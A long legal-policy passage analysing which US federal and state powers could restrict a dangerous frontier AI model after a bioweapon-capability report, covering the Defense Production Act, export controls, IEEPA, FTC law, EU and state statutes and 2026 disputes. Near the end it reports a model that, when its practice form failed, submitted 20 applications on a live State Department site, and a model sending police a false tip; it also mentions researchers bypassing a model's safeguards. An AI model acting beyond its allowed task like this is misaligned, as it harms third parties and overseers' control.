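| Stated use | Likely response to the report | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which models defense manufacturers can rely on | Warn defense buyers, or do nothing if the model is otherwise reliable | Real, if it wants defense customers |
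| Decide whether to support the development of particular models | Fund safer models | Small, unless it wants the money |
| Counter dangerous capabilities | Invest in defenses, such as better screening of DNA orders | None |
| Ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse | Offer money or advice for stronger filters and security | Possibly large, but it could decline |

Defense buyers might not have objected much to a test result showing that a model knew a great deal about pathogens. A missile maker wants a model that works and that an enemy cannot manipulate, and such a model can meet both conditions. A biodefense laboratory might even prefer it. These buyers would probably have cared more about how the company protected the model's weights. A developer that sold mainly to the public could have ignored their opinion.

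The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that test results would help the government decide "whether investments in the defense industrial base are needed" to counter the dangerous capabilities or to ensure that adequate safeguards were in place. This most naturally means that the government would have spent money, not given orders. Elsewhere in the notice, BIS wrote about deciding whether "action is needed" without specifying the action. Its press release on the proposed rule went further and called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but neither the order nor the proposed rule contained any such standards.

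BIS may have had a legal reason to be vague, since a stated plan to block releases would have supported the critics' claim that the reporting duty was a backdoor licensing regime.

Officials could have helped the public most by defending against the capability itself, since this did not depend on the developer. If the report had shown that the model was especially good at helping novices get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the White House could have tightened its screening framework without naming the model. But the framework only encouraged suppliers to screen orders, and the funding condition covered only laboratories with federal grants, so a determined buyer might have found a supplier that did not follow the framework.

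### Whom officials could have told

Section 705(d) of the DPA bars anyone from publishing or disclosing information from survey answers that the president deems confidential, or that the company has asked the government to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A willful breach is a crime. Since BIS treats every answer as confidential, the developer would not have had to request confidentiality. Under Obama's delegation, BIS could have made an exception without going back to the president.

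Officials who wanted to warn the public would have had a good case for an exception, because a terrorist with a pathogen is plainly a threat to homeland security. Their case would have been much weaker if the company had reported, say, that its model gave harmful medical advice, because the exception does not mention ordinary harm to consumers.

However, a warning might have done more harm than good. If officials had told the public that a named model helps novices make biological weapons, terrorists would also have learned which model to use. If the company had not released the model yet, the warning would mainly have helped spies learn whose weights were worth stealing. Officials might sensibly have announced only that some new models had this ability, but even that could have revealed who the developer was, since so few companies were near the reporting thresholds.

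The reports would also have been worth stealing. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" in its notice and asked for comments on how to store it. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI, which could concentrate details of companies' models in federal systems that attackers might target.

Section 705(d) protects only information that the government obtained through section 705. If the AI Safety Institute had tested the model itself after its release and found the same ability, the DPA would not have stopped it from publishing the finding. The developer could also have published its own results, as OpenAI did in September 2024 when it rated its o1-preview model a medium risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

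An official acting alone had far less freedom. Anyone who gave the report to a newspaper without permission would have risked a year in prison, even though releasing the model would not have been an offense under the DPA.

BIS could probably have lawfully shared the report with another federal agency, such as Homeland Security. The DPA does not settle whether officials "disclose" information when they pass it to colleagues elsewhere in the government, but BIS often runs surveys for other agencies, which would make little sense if it could not share what it learned. Section 4.2(a) also required companies to inform "the Federal Government", not only Commerce.

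A repealed paragraph of section 705 supports both sides of the argument over whether the section's ordinary confidentiality rule restricts sharing between agencies. In 1953, Congress barred disclosure of the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, the Korean War price agency, "either to the public or to another Federal agency". The ordinary rule does not mention agencies, so Congress may not have meant it to cover them. But the 1953 paragraph also used the word "disclosed" for a transfer between agencies, so the same word in the ordinary rule could cover such transfers too. A cautious lawyer at BIS might have asked for a formal national-defense determination before sending the report to anyone. Officials would almost certainly have needed one to tell a state health department or an allied government.

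The law was less clear about giving the report to Congress. The 1953 paragraph, which Congress repealed in 1992, made an exception for Congress and its committees, and the DPA's separate rules on foreign investment still contain one. Section 705(d) does not, so officials could have argued that Congress meant the secrecy rule to apply to itself. Courts have been reluctant to read secrecy laws this way. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the D.C. Circuit refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee a company's estimates of its gas reserves, although the company considered them trade secrets. A committee that demanded the developer's report would probably have got it, perhaps on condition that members kept it private. But it would have had to know there was something to ask for, and the order did not require Commerce to tell Congress about an alarming result.

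### What officials said would happen

Biden's officials often explained why they wanted the reports, but they were much less clear about what would follow a bad one. When Biden signed the order, the White House claimed in a statement quoted by Fox News that the order's measures would ensure that AI systems were "safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public", but a duty to report could not ensure that.

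In January 2024, Raimondo said the government wanted the safety data "so we can review it" but did not say what it might do after the review, according to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Days later, the White House listed the reporting requirement among the actions that agencies had completed and announced that it had used the DPA to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", as quoted by Fox News. Buchanan came closest to describing a requirement, saying that companies needed to "meet that bar".

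By September 2024, officials were describing the purpose of the reports more modestly. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said that the proposed reports would help the government "understand the capabilities and security" of advanced systems. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the draft rule, called the rule a way to "identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". Officials may have had a private plan for whom to call if a report was alarming, but no such plan has become public, and it could not have given BIS a legal power that the order left out.

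### Was reporting enough?

Officials' lack of power to stop a dangerous model was publicly known. Two days after the signing, Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) reported that there would be no licensing requirement and called Biden's approach "more carrot than stick". Buccino wrote more bluntly, "Sharing information and evaluating risk holds little value without an enforcement mechanism."

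Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint in DC Journal. Companies had to report their safety measures, he wrote, but "there are no minimum standards for these safety measures", so each developer decided whether its own were adequate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, summarized the practical rule as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us". He nonetheless thought the reporting duty was the most important thing in the order and considered its computing thresholds highly reasonable.

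Green-Lowe wanted the administration to copy its own approach to synthetic DNA, where laboratories that ignored the rules could lose federal money. That would have worked less well on AI developers, because life-sciences laboratories depend heavily on federal grants, while the leading AI companies mostly relied on investors and customers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services to the government, so a condition on those contracts might have influenced them.

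Even with a stop power, officials would have had to decide which results justified using it. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business doubted that the government could assess the companies' training and testing without new money from Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden executive order on artificial intelligence faces enforcement obstacles*. Some people working with NIST said in January 2024 that it lacked the funds or expertise to write adequate testing standards. In the bioweapon case, BIS would have needed biologists to judge whether the volunteers could have made anything dangerous or had only written a more convincing plan.

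Supporters of the duty mostly did not claim it could stop a model. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, said it was reasonable for the government to know what AI companies were doing when their chief executives were warning of superintelligent systems within a couple of years. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called reporting an important step but said "much more is needed", and hoped Congress would provide it.

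Their best argument is that officials would learn of the danger early. Health officials who know that novices will soon have expert help with pathogens can prepare for it, even if they can't prevent it. How much time they would have had is uncertain. BIS's quarterly rule would have given notice of a training run up to six months ahead, but a company can't test the finished model until training ends, which may be shortly before release. Tests on partly trained versions could have given an earlier warning if the company ran them.

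Officials could also have put informal pressure on the developer. A call from the Commerce Secretary would have worried most companies, and she could have cited promises that some had made. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI committed to releasing only models that it rated medium risk or lower after safeguards. If OpenAI had reported a higher rating and released the model anyway, officials would have known that it had broken that commitment.

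A company can refuse informal requests. Raimondo got good results from chip makers in 2021, but she could threaten them with a compulsory survey, whereas the AI developer would already have answered one. Competition would have made a refusal more likely, because a company that delayed its model might have lost customers to a rival with an equally dangerous one. Officials could have tried to persuade all the leading developers to wait, but section 705(d) would have made it hard to tell one company what another had reported, so each would have had to trust the officials' account.

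A report would also have given officials evidence for using other powers, such as Title I of the DPA, export controls or emergency economic powers, each with its own legal conditions. If Congress had learned of the report, it would have had a reason to legislate. After an attack, a developer that had described the danger to BIS could not have claimed in court that it didn't know. Officials who had known about the model and done nothing would have had to explain why, and that prospect would probably have been a stronger incentive to act than anything in the order.

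The reporting duty had an advantage over a voluntary system, under which the developer could have kept its test results to itself. In May 2026, when Trump was preparing his own order, The Daily Record (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, a former technology adviser in Biden's White House, who called the voluntary approach "a very risky strategy that depends on companies willingly providing information to the government". McGuire also wanted regulations to specify which risks the government was testing for, which Biden's order had only partly done.

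Biden's advisers had left open what to do if the government's vetting found a model dangerous, and Trump's advisers faced the same question. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Trump's order would postpone the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order he signed in June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models but does not require licensing or preclearance. The administration has nevertheless required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration must have relied on some other power, because Biden's order was no longer in force and Trump's was voluntary.

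## Which other federal powers could have restricted a dangerous model?

If BIS had received the truthful bioweapon report in the summer of 2024 and officials had wanted to keep the model from American users, they would have needed another law, because the reporting duty gave them no power to do so. Several federal laws let the government ban transactions, direct production or take a company to court. But most of them require a condition, such as a foreign buyer or a shortage, that is missing when an American company releases a model to American customers.

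*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) ranked federal powers by how useful they would be for tracking and licensing advanced models. It put the DPA, export controls, emergency economic powers, funding conditions and consumer protection law near the top. It ranked the president's emergency power over communications networks, the review of foreign investment, and the criminal laws on biological and chemical weapons lower. It also concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. The DPA is much less useful for blocking a release, because a law that helps officials track models may not let them stop one.

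### Title I of the Defense Production Act

Section 101 of the DPA lets the president put defense contracts first. It also gives him a broader power to allocate private companies' goods, services and facilities on whatever terms he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense, according to the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

The government regularly uses the priority power to buy things, including software. In the bioweapon case, it would have given the Pentagon access to the dangerous model before other customers, without affecting their access. Officials might have tried to delay the launch by ordering so much computing that the company had none left for the public. But they would have needed a real defense use for that capacity and had to pay for it, and the company could have rented more computers elsewhere.

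The allocation power comes closer to what officials would have wanted, because under Commerce's Title I regulations an allocation directive can make a company stop producing an item or stop using a facility for a particular purpose. But the same regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the economy, and they rule out retail rationing. Section 101(b) also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. Congress rewrote that limit in 1953 to end most Title I control over civilian trade.

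A dangerous model is not scarce, because the company can copy it in minutes and public use does not reduce the army's access to it. Government lawyers could have replied that section 101(b) mentions only materials, while access to a model running on the company's own computers is a service. The text does leave that gap, but the lawyers would still have had to get around Commerce's own regulations and explain how a ban with no production purpose promoted the national defense in the sense Congress meant.

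A willful breach of Title I is punishable under section 103 by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. As with an ignored survey, the general federal fine statute raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000. The government could also have asked a judge for an order under section 706, and then for contempt fines if the company disobeyed. Many companies would probably have complied without contesting the order, because the DPA protects them from lawsuits by other customers for obeying an order, even if a court later finds it invalid.

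Congress may make Title I stricter in some ways and narrower in others. As drafted in February 2026, the US House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the fine in section 103 to $100,000, which would change little because the general statute already allows fines at least that large. The bill would also allow the president to control a civilian market only during a declared emergency or disaster, and normally for no more than a year.

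Title III of the Defense Production Act would not have helped restrict a dangerous model, since it pays companies to produce more. According to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), the president used it in October 2026 to support domestic oil production and refining.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The clearest example of Title I's limits for AI is a dispute in which officials wanted fewer restrictions on a model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that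 Friday.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explained that the legal answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, the government could have argued that it was buying the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could have argued that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government.

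A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that the DPA does not clearly let the government order products that a company doesn't ordinarily make. Baker also found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein compares such a demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on a weaker statute than the DPA, so the comparison helps Anthropic only a little. An order to retrain might also have raised a free speech objection, if courts regard the choice of a model's values as an editorial decision.

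Either demand would have given one customer more of the model, but in the bioweapon case officials would have wanted to restrict access to it. They could have tried to order a version with stronger safeguards, but the same objection about new products would have applied. The company could also have delivered the safer version to the government and sold the original to everyone else.

No DPA order is known to have followed the threat, so no judge decided what Title I allows. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. These measures were hard to reconcile with a threat that rested on the military's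 need for Claude. Anthropic sued in March. The judge, Rita Lin, first blocked the measures temporarily and in August 2026 ruled for the company. The court described the administrative record behind the measures as "slim", and WNYC reported the ruling under the headline *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions during a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Biden's rule on cloud customers met these conditions because it concerned foreign customers, and it built on an emergency over foreign hacking that Obama had declared in 2015.

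Biden could have restricted the bioweapon model under an existing national emergency, which President Clinton declared in 1994 over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and his successors kept renewing. Within a day, Biden could have signed an order forbidding the developer to give foreigners access to the model. Few companies would have risked the penalties for violating it. In 2024 the civil penalty was about $368,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A willful violation carried a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

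However, a sale by an American developer to an American customer usually involves no foreign interest. Government lawyers might have pointed to the developer's foreign shareholders, since courts read "interest" broadly. But that argument would give the president power over the domestic business of almost any large American company, and a judge would probably have wanted clearer authorization from Congress. The argument is even weaker now that the Supreme Court has struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which also rested on IEEPA.

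A developer could have challenged even a ban on foreign access by arguing that a model's written answers are "information or informational materials," which Congress exempted from IEEPA. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, which had a Chinese owner. The exemption does not protect exports that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons, so officials would have had a stronger legal case if they had also put the model under export controls.

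### Export controls before 2026

BIS, which would have received the bioweapon report, also runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can put an item on a control list, so that exporters need a license for it. It can also send an "is informed" letter telling one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has often sent these letters to chip makers that sell to China, and that the law allows them for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. BIS does not have to publish the letters, or consult anyone outside the government before sending them.

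In 2024, BIS could itself fine an exporter up to about $365,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, and ban it from exporting. Criminal penalties were the same as under IEEPA.

In 2024 no export rule specifically covered model weights. BIS introduced one in January 2025, days before Biden left office, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was also the reporting threshold. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

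BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The replacement covers the hardware and takes effect on publication in the Federal Register. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS used the export control statute to skip the usual notice and comment. Skipping that step makes export controls much faster to issue than most federal regulation.

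The weights rule would not have stopped a release to Americans even if BIS had enforced it. A developer that runs its model as an online service keeps the weights in its own data center, and customers receive only the model's answers. BIS had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

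In June 2026, Commerce applied export controls to the models themselves, and Americans lost access. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related but more restricted Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

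Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) put the directive's arrival at 5:21 pm. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). It could not tell its foreign users from American ones in that time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American organizations on 26 June. Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the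 government on future releases. It also added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

The letter kept a model from the American public for 18 days and led to a stronger safeguard, which is roughly what officials would have wanted in the bioweapon case. Whether the danger justified the restriction is disputed. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a separate letter calling the threat overstated.

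The legal basis is also doubtful. Lutnick cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies and a rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mayer Brown analysis published on Mondaq, Commerce had never treated an AI model as controlled technology. The lawyers noted that Commerce's claim to control remote access contradicts the three published opinions, which are still on the BIS website. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS that power, which suggests that BIS did not have it. The military intelligence rule also names particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners.

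The government has a partial answer because export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Lawfare points out that this arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as instructions for using hacking tools. Giving such an answer to a foreigner would then be an export. That reasoning justifies controlling dangerous answers, but it justifies banning all foreign use only if the company's filters can't separate those answers from harmless ones. Harvard Law Review raised another possible defense for Anthropic, an exception in the export rules for software that is already widely available.

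No court has resolved these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded both the export statute and IEEPA (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes the complaint). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane, which has criticized the letter, represented Legion. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Any challenge would have been difficult because Congress exempted export control decisions from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, leaving mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their statutory power.

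The letter also gave officials influence over other companies. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Trump's June order says that its review of new models is voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions whether a company can safely decline when the government may respond with export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Officials in 2024 had no such example to cite, so a phone call from Commerce would have put less pressure on a company.

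The letter affected Americans only because Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. A company that could verify nationality could obey a similar letter and keep serving all Americans, including any who wanted help with a pathogen.

### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can seek an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to, so it could in principle have gone to court before a model's release.

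The FTC would have had a fairly easy deception case if the developer had told customers that its model could not help with biological weapons while telling BIS that it could. But the FTC would have needed to learn what BIS knew, and an order against deception would mainly have stopped the false claim, so the company could still have released the model after admitting the danger.

An unfairness case would have been more useful but harder to win. The FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The victims of a biological attack would mostly not be the model's customers, and a test on volunteers shows that an attack is possible, not that it is likely. The company would also have pointed to the millions of people who used the model for ordinary work.

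In September 2024, the FTC stretched its unfairness power to cover misuse of an AI product when it accused Rytr, a writing assistant, of giving people the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. The case suggests that a determined FTC might have tried to get a dangerous feature removed in 2024. Because the case was settled, no judge ruled on the FTC's theory.

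The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. In 2024, it could fine a company about $51,700 for each violation of an existing FTC order, and those fines add up quickly when a product has many users.

Product safety law offers a better remedy, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission can ask a court to order the recall of an imminently hazardous product. But the law covers an "article" sold to consumers, which most naturally means a physical object, so the commission would have struggled to persuade a judge that a chatbot was an article.

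### Government contracts

The government can quickly stop buying from a company, and for many reasons. It can also use its purchases to put pressure on other companies. After the February 2026 designation, defense contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their government work, according to DW. A company that makes such a certification falsely to get paid can owe three times the government's losses.

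Losing federal business does not stop a company from selling to other customers. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about three months after the government banned its own agencies from using Claude, although Lin had suspended the ban by then. A supply chain designation would also have been unsuitable for the bioweapon model. One of the main statutes on such designations, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and a developer that honestly reports a dangerous product is not committing sabotage.

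A broader condition on federal contractors might have worked better. Presidents can set contract terms that are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing. Biden could have tried to require every contractor to withhold models that gave novices substantial help with biological weapons, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon would have risked losing valuable contracts if they refused. But officials normally take months to change contract terms, and courts had blocked his vaccine mandate for contractors across much of the country. A developer with few government customers could also have given up its contracts and released the model.

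### Criminal law and nuclear secrets

Anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organization do so, faces up to life in prison under federal law. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends it to be used in a violent crime, or knows that this particular student intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

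The developer in the example would have committed neither offense. It knew that some customer might misuse its model, but it did not know of one who would. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court similarly held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew that the Islamic State used their services. If the developer had learned that a particular customer was building a weapon and had kept answering, it could have been prosecuted. The natural response would have been to close that customer's account, which would not have affected the model's release.

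The government can get an injunction against violations of the biological weapons law, but a judge would have needed evidence of someone's weapons plan. Without it, prosecutors would have had to wait for an attack.

If a model had produced secret details of nuclear weapon design, officials could have used the Atomic Energy Act against the model's release to Americans. Under the Act, such information is secret even if a private citizen works it out, and the government can ask a court to stop its publication. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, first with a temporary order and then, within about three weeks, with a longer one. The government dropped the case later that year after others published similar information. The Act has no equivalent for pathogens or hacking, and a developer would have argued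 that one forbidden subject did not justify withholding a general-purpose model.

### The powers compared

The table applies each power to an American developer that has reported truthfully, with penalties as they stood in 2024. The speeds are estimates.

| Power | What triggers it | What it can order | Maximum penalty for a company | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | A defense need; for control of a civilian market, a shortage | Priority for defense orders; allocation of supplies | $200,000, plus contempt fines | Days to weeks | A model is not scarce |
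| IEEPA | A national emergency with a foreign source | A ban on dealings that involve foreigners | $1 million criminal; civil, about $368,000 or twice the transaction | A day | Does not normally reach domestic sales |
| Export controls | A risky export | A license before foreigners get access | $1 million criminal; civil, about $365,000 or twice the transaction | Hours | Remote use may not be an export |
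| Consumer protection | Deception or likely consumer injury | An injunction or changes to the product | About $51,700 per breach of an existing order | Weeks to months | Hard to prove likely injury |
| Government contracts | A decision by the buyer | Loss of federal business | Lost revenue | Days; months for new terms | The company can keep selling to the public |
| Criminal law | Knowing help with a crime | Prosecution; sometimes an injunction | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss | Months to years | No criminal knowledge |
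| Atomic Energy Act | Secret nuclear weapons information | An injunction against publication | $500,000, plus contempt fines | Days | Covers only nuclear information |

Export controls were the most plausible choice in 2024. BIS would already have had the report, and the rules on biological weapons would have suited this model better than the military intelligence rule suited Fable 5. A letter sent the day before the launch would probably have delayed it, because a company without nationality checks would have had to close the service to everyone or risk prosecution. If the company had sued, it could have relied on the three published opinions and would have had a good chance of winning. It could also have avoided a lawsuit by verifying its users, which might have taken a few weeks.

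A license requirement would have raised a different problem if a developer planned to post its weights online. A public download can't easily exclude foreigners, so the requirement would in effect have blocked the release to Americans too. But export rules generally do not cover software that its owner publishes for anyone to use, and the developer would have argued that this exemption covered its weights. BIS could have changed the rule. In 2020 it kept control over files for 3D-printing guns even when people post them online, and it could have written a similar exception for dangerous weights without waiting for public comments. The developer would then have claimed a First Amendment right to publish, as programmers did with some success in the 1990s over encryption code. That claim would have been stronger than any objection to the reporting survey, because BIS would have been forbidding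 publication rather than asking questions.

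## How does this backing compare with other AI reporting duties?

The AI laws that Europe, California and New York have passed since 2023 allow larger fines than the 2023 reporting duty did. Only the European law lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market. The White House's demand for incident reports in October 2026 used tougher language than Biden's order, but it cited no law.

### The EU AI Act

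The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The rules apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, including American companies.

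The Act also requires developers of these models to test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that had run no tests could truthfully report that to BIS, but in Europe the same answer would be evidence of a violation.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or up to €15 million if its revenue is below €500 million. The same maximum applies to incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's questions. Unlike BIS, the Commission imposes its fines itself. A company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

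In the bioweapon example, the AI Act would have required the developer to reduce the risk as well as report it honestly, and its leaky filters might not have been enough. The Commission could have tested the model itself, then asked the company to strengthen the filters or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request faces the same 3 percent fine.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict models only since 2 August 2026, so it is hard to predict how readily it will do so. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Before acting, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which will take longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had to obey Lutnick's letter. A European restriction would also not prevent Americans from using the model.

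### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. For each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but the public still learns far more than it could have from BIS's confidential survey.

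Large developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest equivalent to the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

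SB 53 as enacted sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The act gives nobody the power to stop a release, but it makes a company's own promises enforceable. The bioweapon developer would have violated the act by releasing its model only if its framework had ruled out releasing a model with such results. Each company still chooses its own standard, as it did under Biden's order, but California can punish it for ignoring that standard.

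New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the fines, so the office will be able to read an alarming report but not act on it, much like BIS in 2024.

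Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315, but the table below omits it because its penalty and start date are unconfirmed.

The federal government may challenge state laws of this kind. In January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi set up a Justice Department group to fight state AI laws in court. A newer task force in the department will take over its work, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

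### The White House's demand of October 2026

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new name for AI. The Force faced its first test within days, when Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had filed applications on a live State Department website.

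*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

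On 9 October the task force responded with a statement telling AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force wrote, calling it "a critical national security obligation". The Axios article *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full.

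The statement cited no statute, regulation or executive order. The closest it came to a legal basis was mentioning a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, presumably the accord six companies signed at the White House in September. That accord is voluntary, and Trump has described it as "morally binding". The demand also covered all AI companies, including those that never signed.

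The statement also did not name a penalty. It said that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but Curi and colleagues pointed out that it did not make clear how the government would enforce this. A company that had stayed silent would therefore have broken no law identified in the statement, whereas willful silence was a crime under the 2023 duty.

The federal law against false statements also covers voluntary reports, so a company that knowingly reported 20 applications as two could face the same $500,000 maximum fine as one that lied to BIS.

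The FTC could also try to enforce the accord indirectly. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. If a company publicly promised certain safeguards and did not adopt them, the FTC might call the promise deceptive. It could not use this approach against a company that made no such promise.

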